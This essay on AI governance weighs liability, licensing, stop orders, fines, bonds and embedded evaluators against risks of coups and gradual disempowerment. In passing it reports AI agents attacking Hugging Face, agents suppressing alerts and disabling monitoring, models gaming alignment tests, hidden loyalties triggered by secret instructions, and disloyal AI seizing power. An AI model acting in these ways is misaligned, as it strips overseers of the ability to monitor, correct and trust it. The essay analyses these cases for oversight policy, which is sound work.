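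David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replies with a historical example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Owning the old sources of wealth therefore does not guarantee a share of the new ones. But many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, and today's investors can buy shares in AI companies, so I think the example only slightly weakens the objection.

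Kulveit argues in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that the most capable AI advisers will probably come from a powerful company or government, so they may not faithfully represent the person they advise. This matters a great deal for most people, but less for a president or chief executive, who may have some control over how the adviser is trained.

The disagreement affects what the law could do. If a small group keeps control, legislators at least know whom to tax and regulate. If competition pushes every company and government in a direction none of them wants, a rule that binds only a few may just put those few at a disadvantage.

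Another objection is that people will fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts like those of Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe only feedback that makes the danger worse, and leave out the movements and political conflicts that new technologies have often provoked. The state lawsuits against OpenAI and Meta are small examples of such resistance.

Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that each form of resistance could weaken as AI spreads. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and governments could use AI to predict protests and stop them early. Jedlička seems more persuasive about the next few years, while employers still need workers and armies still need soldiers. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right about later years, waiting to respond to problems as they appear, as *Thoughts on Gradual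 Disempowerment* suggests, is risky because people would be trying to regain influence after losing much of their ability to demand it.

Wages might not give much warning. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation, then collapse before AI can do every task. They suggest also tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major business decisions AI makes.

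Power could also stay widely spread for less dramatic reasons. 80,000 Hours lists several: AI may turn out less capable than many people expect, existing institutions may share out the gains, and people who want power may fear that AI would turn on them. Hadshar still considers extreme concentration likely enough to be very worrying. Fear of disloyal AI would deter only cautious plotters. One commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that reckless plotters would create a second danger, because they would have to trust AI to seize power while having few people to keep it under control, so a disloyal system could easily take power for itself.

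### Limits on who can direct powerful models

Since damages would come too late after a successful coup, rules have to stop any one person from directing the most powerful models alone. An AI company could require several senior people to approve changes to a model's instructions and keep records that none of them could delete. Hadshar also suggests:

- giving legislatures and auditors access to the most capable models, so that no company or agency has a large advantage
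- writing contracts between AI companies and governments that limit each side's influence
- auditing models for hidden loyalties and protecting them from tampering
- protecting employees who report a plot
- building data centres in several democracies

Each of these safeguards could fail. The people who have to approve a change may all be part of the plot, and auditors may miss a loyalty that an AI shows only after a secret instruction. But a plotter who had to get past all the safeguards would need more accomplices, any of whom might refuse or talk.

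Another approach, proposed by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues in *Law-Following AI* (2025), is to design AI agents that refuse to break important laws even when the person they work for orders it. They are especially concerned that governments could otherwise acquire perfectly obedient "AI henchmen". Weil also thinks something like this will probably be necessary for government use. Unlike liability, a refusal works even when the official giving the order is immune from suit.

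However, a law-following AI can prevent only the abuses that the law forbids. In 1933 the German parliament passed an Enabling Act that let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. AI that obeyed whatever law was in force might have helped that government carry out what followed. Someone must also decide whose reading of the law the AI accepts when lawyers disagree, and if the president's lawyers decide, the AI will do little to limit the president's power.

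Another advantage of human soldiers is that each one decides separately whether to obey, whereas copies of one model will probably all respond to an order in the same way. An army would be harder to misuse if it used models from several developers and kept people in the positions where a refusal could stop a coup. This would make the army somewhat slower, and governments might refuse to do it unless rival countries did the same.

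### Watching the government

Legislatures can restrict what officials do with AI without waiting for anyone to prove an injury. Massachusetts limits police use of facial recognition, and some cities, including Minneapolis, have banned government agencies from using it. Someone outside the agencies, such as an independent inspector who reports to the legislature, still has to check that they obey these rules.

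AI companies can also refuse to help. Curl and Rozenshtein cite an early 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a flashpoint over AI surveillance. A refusal may protect the public for a while, but nobody elected a company's managers to set the limits of state power. A government can also look for another supplier, whereas a statute would bind every supplier and agency.

Hadshar points out that stronger government oversight of AI companies could prevent a company from seizing power but make it easier for government officials to do so. This risk is smaller if the officials who inspect AI companies are independent of those who command the police and the army.

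Kulveit and colleagues suggest countering gradual disempowerment by taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and limiting what AI systems may own. They regard these measures mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to avoid it, and a country that adopts strict rules alone may lose influence to countries that don't. Giving citizens shares in AI companies might protect them better than annual payments, since officials would have to confiscate the shares to withhold the income. But a government that no longer needed its citizens might be willing to do that.

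### When regulation itself concentrates power

Competition authorities can act before a company dominates the market, for example by blocking a merger or banning exclusive contracts for chips. They don't need to calculate an overcharge for every customer. Deciding how many AI developers there should be is harder.

Curl and Rozenshtein give arguments for and against having several AI developers. With several, one may notice a fault that another has missed, and one company's error does less damage. But competition may lead companies to neglect safety, and regulators find it easier to watch a few companies than dozens. Hadshar adds that a sole developer would face no race and that fewer people would have access to dangerous capabilities. But a contest to become that sole developer could make companies and governments take greater risks.

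Rules for AI developers can unintentionally reduce the number of developers. Suppose a licence requires companies to spend $50 million a year on testing and security. That is about 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion, but half the revenue of a company that takes in $100 million. The smaller company may have to close or sell itself to the larger one, and large companies may support the licence for that reason. Curl and Rozenshtein cite Tim Wu's argument that concentrated industries gain enough lobbying power to capture their regulators.

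Controls on chips and computing power are useful because a few suppliers control much of the market, so a regulator can reach developers and users who would otherwise be hard to find. But they raise a similar problem, since whoever decides who gets the chips can favor political allies. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening society's defenses where possible, for example by finding and repairing software flaws, partly because restrictions on dangerous capabilities often need central enforcement.

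Some risks may still justify requiring a licence. Limiting the requirement to the most capable models would spare most small companies, and public funding for safety tests would reduce the cost for new competitors. An agency separate from the departments that buy AI for the police and the army should grant the licences under published criteria. Courts should be able to review its refusals quickly, because a developer that waits five years for a ruling may be out of business by the time it wins.

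## Can the threat of lawsuits make the danger worse?

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can make AI more dangerous in two ways. Evidence of danger helps people sue the company that found it, so a company may prefer not to look. And a company that already faces damages it can't pay has little left to lose, so it may try a risky project that could save it.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

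A test showing that a model is dangerous can help a plaintiff prove that the model caused an injury. It can also show that the company knew about the danger, which exposes the company to punitive damages. Companies already have reasons to avoid bad news about their products, such as protecting their reputation, and the threat of lawsuits adds another.

Suppose a model will do $100 million of harm if its developer doesn't test it, and the victims would have a 30% chance of winning in court. The developer expects to pay $30 million. Testing would let the developer prevent half the harm, but the results would raise the victims' chance of winning to 90%. It would then expect to pay $45 million, even before punitive damages. Testing would save the developer money only if the victims' chance stayed below 60%.

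The same problem can affect how a developer releases a model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can keep records that would help victims of a cyberattack trace the attack to that model. If anyone can download the model, victims will often be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Fear of liability can therefore push a developer toward making the model downloadable, which is the riskier kind of release.

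The threat of lawsuits may also discourage a company from monitoring its users. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That may be true, but a company that scanned conversations for signs of violence would find it harder to make that argument. However, the law can encourage monitoring if courts treat a failure to use readily available monitoring as negligence.

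Makers of cars and chemicals have similar reasons to avoid testing, but they answer to federal agencies that can investigate them or demand information. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable system for AI, although California and New York now require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols. Most of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. If those companies don't investigate whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon, few outsiders can.

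### Evidence from cyberattacks

After a cyberattack, a company also has to decide what to investigate and write down. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and other professionals between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report on a breach, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

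Some lawyers also kept safety recommendations out of the reports that investigators did write. One worried that if a report listed nine improvements and the client made only three, the list would look bad after another attack.

Two of the interviews suggest that lawyers avoid written reports because of lawsuits. After a 2020 court decision made lawyers less confident that they could keep such reports secret, one lawyer went from having a written report in about 75% of cases to having one in fewer than 25%. Another requested full reports only when the attackers had stolen no personal information, because then nobody was likely to demand a copy.

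Schwarcz and colleagues caution that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They found many of the lawyers they interviewed through lists of firms that insurers recommend, and those who got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to oppose written reports. They also mention a more cynical explanation, that stressing confidentiality helps lawyers stay in charge of profitable work. They didn't measure whether companies without reports suffered more attacks.

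Investigating a past attack is also different from testing a model before release. But the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* quotes another finding from the interviews that is closer to pre-release testing. Lawyers said they had tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses. Ramakrishnan also cites work by the law professors Wendy Wagner and Margaret Berger on why manufacturers of toxic products may rationally choose not to test them. Together, these findings make the effect plausible for AI, but nobody has measured its size.

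### OpenAI's reports as evidence against it

OpenAI's recent disclosures have already appeared in lawsuits. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company published a technical report and commissioned an independent one (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). In October it reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. California's attorney general cited both findings when he sued OpenAI in November, as Boone reports.

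Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other advocacy groups, targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It relies on reports that several developers were investigating thousands of incidents in which their models acted without human control. A developer that searches its records for more incidents may therefore produce evidence for another complaint.

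California's Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI disclosed too little, answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the allegation is true, fear of liability is one possible reason, but a company might also want to protect trade secrets or keep other hackers from learning about its weaknesses.

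The threat of lawsuits has not stopped all disclosure, since OpenAI published its November research after eight states had sued it and cited its earlier admissions. But OpenAI could hardly have hidden the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face discovered it first. Outsiders can't tell what the company would have tested or published if nobody could sue.

### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits can also force companies to reveal what they know, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. The American tobacco cases of the 1990s produced millions of pages of company records, including evidence that manufacturers had long known more about the dangers of smoking than they admitted. Ramakrishnan cites a study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found evidence that private lawsuits helped start car recalls.

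The chatbot suicide cases have drawn attention to how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine used. His estate alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by one day. It also alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to try to provoke the model into dangerous behavior. The plaintiff in another case alleges that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

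These are allegations, and they aren't better supported just because several plaintiffs repeat them. They appeared in complaints, which plaintiffs file before a court can order a company to hand over documents, so the allegations probably came from news reports or former employees. We may learn more from the documents. Bernard and Hendrix report that many of the private cases are now in a single coordinated proceeding in California, which could make it cheaper for the plaintiffs to obtain and study the evidence.

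OpenAI's response shows how testing can help a defendant. The company says that its tests covered effects on users' mental health, that GPT-4o passed, and that its published safety scorecard shows this. A company that had done no testing could not make this argument. In the earlier example, if juries found the testing record so persuasive that victims had only a 40% chance of winning, the developer would expect to pay $20 million instead of $30 million, so it would test.

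This defence works best when the test results are good or the company fixes the problems it finds. It gives a company less reason to run a test that might reveal a problem nobody can fix, though such tests matter most for frontier models. A company might even choose tests it expects to pass.

Court orders can't produce evidence that never existed. After the Hugging Face attack, Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve records of its testing procedures, monitoring systems and employees' concerns, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Such a demand may stop a company from deleting a bad test result, but the company can still decide not to run the test. Plaintiffs also need experts to explain the records. Ramakrishnan notes that many outside experts used to work for the companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access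 to models.

### Gambling with the victims' money

Liability's other perverse effect begins after a disaster, while the company waits for the courts to decide what it owes. In what economists call gambling for resurrection, the company takes a bet that would normally be foolish, because winning would save it and losing would cost its owners nothing more.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion and can choose between two projects. The cautious one is certain to earn $1 billion. The rushed one has a 10% chance of earning $30 billion, an 89% chance of losing $5 billion, and a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm and leaving the company with nothing. The table shows how much the owners would expect to end up with if the company owed nothing, and how much they and the victims would expect if it already owed $20 billion for an earlier disaster.

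| Project | Owners, if the company owes nothing | Owners, if it owes $20 billion | Victims of the earlier disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $11 billion | $0 | $11 billion |
| Rushed | $8.45 billion | $2 billion | $6.45 billion |

A company with no debt chooses the cautious project, but a company that owes $20 billion chooses the rushed one because its owners keep something only if that project succeeds. The earlier victims lose $4.55 billion on average, and everyone else faces another $2 billion of expected harm.

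The gamble is less attractive if the company might win in court. In this example, it is worth taking only if the owners think the chance of having to pay the $20 billion is above about 56%. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks a negligence rule would cause less gambling than strict liability, since a company that might persuade a jury it was careful still has something to lose. Further recklessness could also turn the jury against it.

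This has happened in other industries. During the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, many insolvent lenders stayed open and made risky investments with depositors' money. They could keep attracting deposits because the government insured them. But an AI developer facing ruin would find it harder to pay for a large training run, because new investors would expect much of their money to go to the victims. A failing company's lenders can also restrain it, as they seem to have done with polluters after the 2008 bankruptcy ruling.

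The danger is therefore greatest when a developer still has plenty of cash and computing power as the claims arrive. It could release a finished model early or cut testing time without building anything new. A government rescue might not remove the temptation to do so, because the executives could still expect to lose their wealth and position.

### Would extra penalties help?

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) suggested strict liability for some risks, partly because a company would have less to fear from documents that made it look careless. Ramakrishnan now thinks strict liability could be worse than the problem it was meant to solve. Victims would need to prove little except that a model caused harm, so evidence of causation would be even more damaging. A developer that released a model in an untraceable way would also no longer have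 to worry that a jury would call the release negligent, although evidence of bad conduct could still increase the award.

Ramakrishnan offers four other changes that legislatures could make. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident, or to take reasonable steps to do so. It would also pay extra if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate such risks regularly. After a catastrophe, directors and senior managers would be personally liable if the company lacked such investigators. They could also be liable if the company did not use a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the disaster.

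Extra damages could work for ordinary harms. In the earlier example of the untested model, a penalty of just over $50 million would make testing the cheaper choice. But if the victims had only a 3% chance of winning without test results, instead of 30%, the penalty would have to exceed $1.4 billion, or 14 times the compensation. The more ignorance protects a company, the larger the penalty has to be, but American courts rarely allow punitive damages above nine times the compensation.

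Penalties for not hiring independent investigators are easier to apply, because a court can check whether the developer hired them. But deciding who counts as independent is difficult when so many experts have ties to the industry. A developer could also meet the requirement by hiring an investigator who asks few awkward questions.

Personal liability is the most promising change for a company already close to bankruptcy, because its managers may still have personal wealth to lose. Some states are already trying a version of this. Florida's Attorney General, alleging reckless and willful conduct, is seeking to hold OpenAI's Sam Altman personally liable, and Texas has also sued him, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. But companies commonly buy insurance for their directors, so a legislature would have to limit what that insurance could cover. Even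 then, a director who already expected to lose everything might still gamble.

The rule about other developers' precautions would give courts a concrete standard and push slower companies to catch up. But it would do little to make any company be the first to adopt a new precaution, and companies might prefer that none of them adopt one.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes could fully offset the incentives liability creates, especially when developers most need to investigate new risks and the harm could bankrupt them. He says little about why each would fall short, but his doubt seems justified. All four apply only after someone has sued successfully, which is less likely if the company has avoided gathering evidence. Extra damages also do little to deter a company that already can't pay.

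Schwarcz and colleagues propose a different remedy for cyberattacks, in which investigators' work stays confidential but companies must disclose specific facts about what happened. A similar rule could let AI developers investigate more freely without hiding the results from victims. But developers could still choose not to investigate at all unless the law also required testing.

### Why Ramakrishnan changed his mind

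In May 2024, Ramakrishnan and his co-authors called tort law's role important but subsidiary, and said they would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. Weil replied in August that liability should be the centerpiece. The next month, Ramakrishnan published an article in the Wall Street Journal headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". He argued that detailed regulation might be premature, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared and people understood little about AI safety.

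He now writes that such capabilities are emerging while the understanding of safety is still at an early stage. One of his examples is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that a new model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

The May 2024 article had already warned that fear of liability could discourage companies from investigating and documenting risks. This perverse incentive was easier to tolerate when the undiscovered risks were probably small. Ramakrishnan still defends negligence as the main basis for lawsuits against AI developers, but he no longer thinks lawsuits can be the main way to control the most serious dangers.

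## What can rules made before the harm do that damages cannot?

Damages require a victim, a working court and a company that can pay. A rule that applies before the harm can bind a company that has not yet harmed anyone, even if the company could never pay for the catastrophe it risks causing. However, someone has to decide in advance what the rule should require, and nobody yet knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe.

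| Instrument | What triggers it | What officials must know | The failure of liability it avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission (a licence) | A developer wants to train, use or release a model | How much evidence of safety is enough | Nobody could pay for the catastrophe |
| Required safety evidence | The same step, or a fixed date | How to check the evidence | Companies may prefer not to look for danger |
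| Stop order | Signs of danger, or a breach | That something is wrong, in time to act | Lawsuits take years |
| Fine for a breach | The breach, even if nobody gets hurt | What the company did and what it gained | Nobody can sue over a near miss without a victim |
| Tax on risk | The risky activity | How dangerous each developer's activity is | Victims may never sue |
| Deposited bond | Starting the activity | How large a deposit to demand | The company's money may be gone before anyone claims it |
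| Public research funding | A budget decision | Which research is promising | Developers gain little by making competitors safer |

### Permission and safety evidence

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a licensing regime in which companies need a regulator's permission for certain activities, such as developing or deploying an especially dangerous system. A refusal protects the public whether the company is rich or poor.

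How much harm a rule can prevent depends largely on when the company has to ask for permission. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behavior, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model that only the company's staff can use might still escape their control or sabotage its successor.

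Permission before release would therefore come too late for some of the worst risks. One solution is to require separate permission for a large training run, for use inside the company and for release. Before training there is no model to test, so a regulator would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and its earlier models. These stages protect the public only if the regulator sometimes refuses permission. Each stage also adds delay, and if a harmless model takes six months to approve, the public goes without it for six months.

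Permission to use an AI system is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. A developer can present that evidence in a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by test results, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring a safety case reverses the burden of proof. In a negligence suit the victim has to show that the company was careless, but here the company has to show that its model is safe enough. A developer no longer gains by avoiding tests that might reveal danger, because it can't get permission without the results.

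It is hard to know how much the evidence proves. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model sabotages its monitors in fewer than one task in a million. By a standard statistical rule, the developer needs about three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident. The tests also have to resemble real work, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to game those tests. Cotra adds that companies don't usually make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around such claims. Since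 a developer could choose claims that are easy to support, a regulator would also need to say which questions the developer must answer.

### Stop orders

A stop order requires a company to halt a training run, withdraw a model or disconnect it from the internet. The regulator needs to know only that the model appears dangerous, not how to build a safe one. The order also works on a company that already owes more than it can pay, whose owners might otherwise gamble on a rushed project.

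The main weakness of a shutdown order is that it can come too late. OpenAI's agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, so an order that took three days to obtain would have come after the attack ended. No order can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or that a thief has copied. Officials might also hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals and banks rely on. They could agree with each developer beforehand which warning signs will trigger a pause and who will carry it out.

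### Fines for breaches that hurt nobody

Police can fine a driver for running a red light at an empty junction. In the same way, a regulator could fine a developer for skipping a required test. The regulator would have to prove only that the developer skipped the test. It would not have to prove that the model hurt anyone or estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

Suppose skipping the test saves the developer $100 million and the regulator detects half of all such breaches. A fine of $150 million would cost the developer only $75 million on average, so it would still skip the test. The fine has to exceed

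$100 million ÷ 0.5 = $200 million

If the regulator detected only one breach in ten, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion.

The fine needed to deter a breach depends on what the company gains from it, so it can be far smaller than the harm from a catastrophe. A developer with $5 billion could pay a large enough fine for a breach that gained it $100 million, as long as the regulator detected more than 2% of such breaches. But if releasing an untested model early would gain the developer $10 billion, and the regulator detected half of such breaches, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. Better inspections would lower the required fine, but never below the $10 billion gain, so the regulator would have to prevent the release.

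A large fine also enforces bad rules as effectively as good ones. If a test costs $100 million and prevents only $10 million of expected harm, a developer will still run it to avoid a $200 million fine for skipping it. A fine based on the expected harm would let the developer skip the test and pay instead, but someone would have to estimate that harm to set the fine.

The US Constitution's ban on excessive fines may limit fines for harmless breaches. In United States v. Bajakajian (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 that a man had failed to report when leaving the country, partly because he had caused little harm. A statute that tied the fine to the company's gain and explained the danger behind the rule would be easier to defend.

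### Taxes on risk

A tax on risk makes a developer pay for danger before anything goes wrong. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, finds that such a tax gives poor incentives if it leaves out things that strongly affect the expected harm. Liability avoids this problem because the company pays for whatever harm occurs, so the state doesn't have to estimate the expected harm. Shavell would therefore use liability in full and add a tax only for harm over which nobody sues.

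A tax on computing power would discourage developers from training large models but give them no reason to train those models carefully. A tax discount for passing independent tests would help only if the tests measured the danger well.

The tax would have to charge for the harm that damages can't cover. That is a small share of the harm from ordinary injuries, but nearly all of the harm from a catastrophe that no company could pay for, where the estimates used to set the tax are least reliable. This supports Weil's doubts about taxing AI risk, although even a crude tax might be better than charging nothing.

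### Deposits and public research

A bond is money that a company deposits before it starts and gets back if it follows the rules or causes no harm. American coal mining companies, for example, generally have to post bonds to cover the cost of restoring the land. Bonds are especially useful for delayed harm, because they make a company set money aside for future victims while it is still in business.

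Bonds do less to prevent catastrophes. Suppose a developer with $5 billion deposits $2 billion, which it loses if its model causes a catastrophe. At a 1% risk, it expects to lose $20 million of the deposit, but a catastrophe would cost it that money even without a bond. The deposit is a stronger deterrent if the developer also loses it for breaking a safety rule. If the regulator detects half of all breaches, breaking the rule then costs the developer $1 billion on average.

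Tying up the money is expensive. If the government pays 4% interest on the $2 billion and the company could have earned 7%, the bond costs the company $60 million a year. A regulator may be tempted to accept a promise to pay instead. Several states accepted such promises from large coal companies, and some of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

Public funding can pay for safety research that is worth more than it costs but that no single developer would fund. Suppose a $300 million research programme would produce a safety technique worth $100 million to each of five developers. The technique would be worth $500 million in total, but a developer paying for it alone would lose $200 million. This is why Weil supports public subsidies and prizes for safety research.

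Officials can fund research without knowing how dangerous any particular company is. They still have to pick promising projects, or define a prize clearly enough to tell when someone has won it. But funding can't make a developer use the results. If a new technique made a model slower or less profitable, a developer might ignore it unless a rule or the threat of damages made it worth using.

### The value of waiting

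Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is most valuable when harm is hard to reverse or happens too fast for anyone to respond. The same reasoning can justify delaying a step that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model for anyone to download.

Suppose publishing a model carries a 1% risk of a $1 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $10 billion, and waiting a year would cost $5 billion in lost benefits. If a year of testing were certain to reveal the danger in time to avert it, waiting would save an expected $10 billion, twice what it cost. If testing had only a 50% chance of doing so, waiting would break even.

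If no one learns anything from the delay, the developer publishes the same model a year later with the same 1% risk, and society has paid $5 billion to postpone the danger. The delay is then worthwhile only if someone uses the time in another way, such as by repairing software the model could attack. If the repairs halved the possible loss to $500 billion, waiting would again break even.

Testing can also raise false alarms. Suppose a safe model would bring $50 billion in benefits, and the tests wrongly reject 5% of safe models. The false alarms cost about $2.5 billion on average, which halves the net gain from waiting. If the tests wrongly rejected more than about 10%, it would be better not to wait.

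Waiting is less valuable when the developer can reverse the next step. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer may learn more from releasing it to a few users than from another year of tests, and can withdraw it if something goes wrong. This works only if signs of trouble appear before a catastrophe does.

Liability alone might not persuade a company to delay publishing a model. A developer with $81 billion to lose would save an expected $810 million by avoiding a 1% risk of losing everything. It would therefore refuse to wait if it had to bear even a fifth of the $5 billion cost of the delay, or $1 billion. Waiting would also achieve little if a competitor published an equally dangerous model in the meantime, so a required delay works best when it applies to every developer with a similar model.

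### What regulators don't know

Weil argues that the rules most clearly worth having are ones that developers would probably follow anyway if they expected to pay for the harm they cause. For any other rule, an agency has to estimate the danger, the cost of complying, the innovation lost and the safety gained. Developers know more about all of these than the agency does.

Rules can also go out of date. A testing requirement written for chatbots may not cover what AI agents can do when they run for days on their own. Even van der Merwe and colleagues, who prefer regulation to liability, acknowledge that regulators may not keep up with the technology. They add that companies may find it easier to influence one agency than courts in many states. Weil also objects that a company gains nothing from exceeding a rule, so rules don't encourage developers to look for better precautions.

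Ramakrishnan's proposal partly addresses this, because it doesn't depend on officials writing a list of precautions. Developers would have a legal duty to investigate and reduce their risks. Independent experts, from private firms or the government, would have the legal power to check that developers did this competently. The duty would go out of date more slowly than a list, since the experts could expect better methods as the science improved. In an earlier article, Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball wrote that reducing uncertainty about the risks is arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation for now.

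The experts would also need to be independent. With a legal right of access, they would no longer depend on the companies' goodwill to see the models, but many would still have friendships and shareholdings in the industry.

But legal power can't supply knowledge that nobody has. If experts can't tell whether a model is safe, a licensing rule that requires proof of safety would block its release, while liability would let the developer release it and pay for any harm later, if it can. Weil is right that both systems require someone to judge the risk, but waiting for a lawsuit to do so is a poor approach when the first failure could be a catastrophe.

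### Using rules and liability together

Shavell's model shows how liability can make up for some of a regulator's ignorance. Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm at the safer of two developers and $4.9 billion at the riskier one. A developer that spends x million dollars on care has an accident with probability 1/(1 + x), so the chance is 10% with $9 million of spending and 2% with $49 million.

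Ideally, the safer developer would spend $9 million on care and the riskier one $69 million. The regulator knows the average harm is $2.5 billion, but it can't tell which developer is which, so it has to set one standard for both. If it relies on the standard alone, its best option is to require $49 million of care, which is too much for the safer developer and too little for the riskier one.

The table shows the combined cost of care and expected harm for the two developers. The share in the first column allows for failed claims and for harm beyond what the company can pay.

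| Share of the harm developers expect to pay | Liability alone | Standard alone | Both together | Best standard to combine with liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $158 million | $198 million | $158 million | None |
| 25% | $198 million | $198 million | $193 million | $9 million |
| 2% | $575 million | $198 million | $198 million | $49 million |

At 25%, the threat of damages leads the riskier developer to spend $34 million, so the regulator can set the standard at $9 million, which suits the safer developer, and rely on liability to make the riskier one do more. At 2%, the riskier developer would spend only about $9 million on its own, so the regulator has to raise the standard to $49 million again, and liability adds nothing.

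Weil's objection about rewarding extra safety is therefore strongest when companies expect to pay a substantial share of the harm. If they expect to pay only 2%, liability doesn't reward extra safety much either. Weil's penalties for near misses are meant to raise that share, so the case for putting liability at the centre depends heavily on whether those penalties would work. Without them, it makes sense to rely more on liability for injuries that companies can pay for and more on strict rules for catastrophes.

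Rules can also strengthen lawsuits. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts treat a breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, but usually don't treat compliance as proof of reasonable care. They advise legislatures to be cautious about protecting companies that comply from liability, because this would remove the incentive to do more than the rule requires.

Real regulators would know less than this example assumes. If they set the standard too low in the last row, liability would do little to correct the mistake.

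### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, AI companies began to adopt part of Ramakrishnan's proposal voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same month.

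On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require certain redactions.

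METR's first results show how much those redactions matter. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose these cuts and say whether its findings depended on the removed evidence, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

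METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR could publish this disagreement, which is a check on a company that cares about its reputation, but it could not make Anthropic act on it.

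Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR itself acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. The comparison with banks is also limited, because American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records and their agencies can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, while METR has neither power.

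OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, the company named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control, and it may publicly explain the limits on its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

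Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior, and they will see models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI can refuse. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That last restriction is serious because some of the worst risks may come from those models. However, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can publicly report which requests OpenAI refused.

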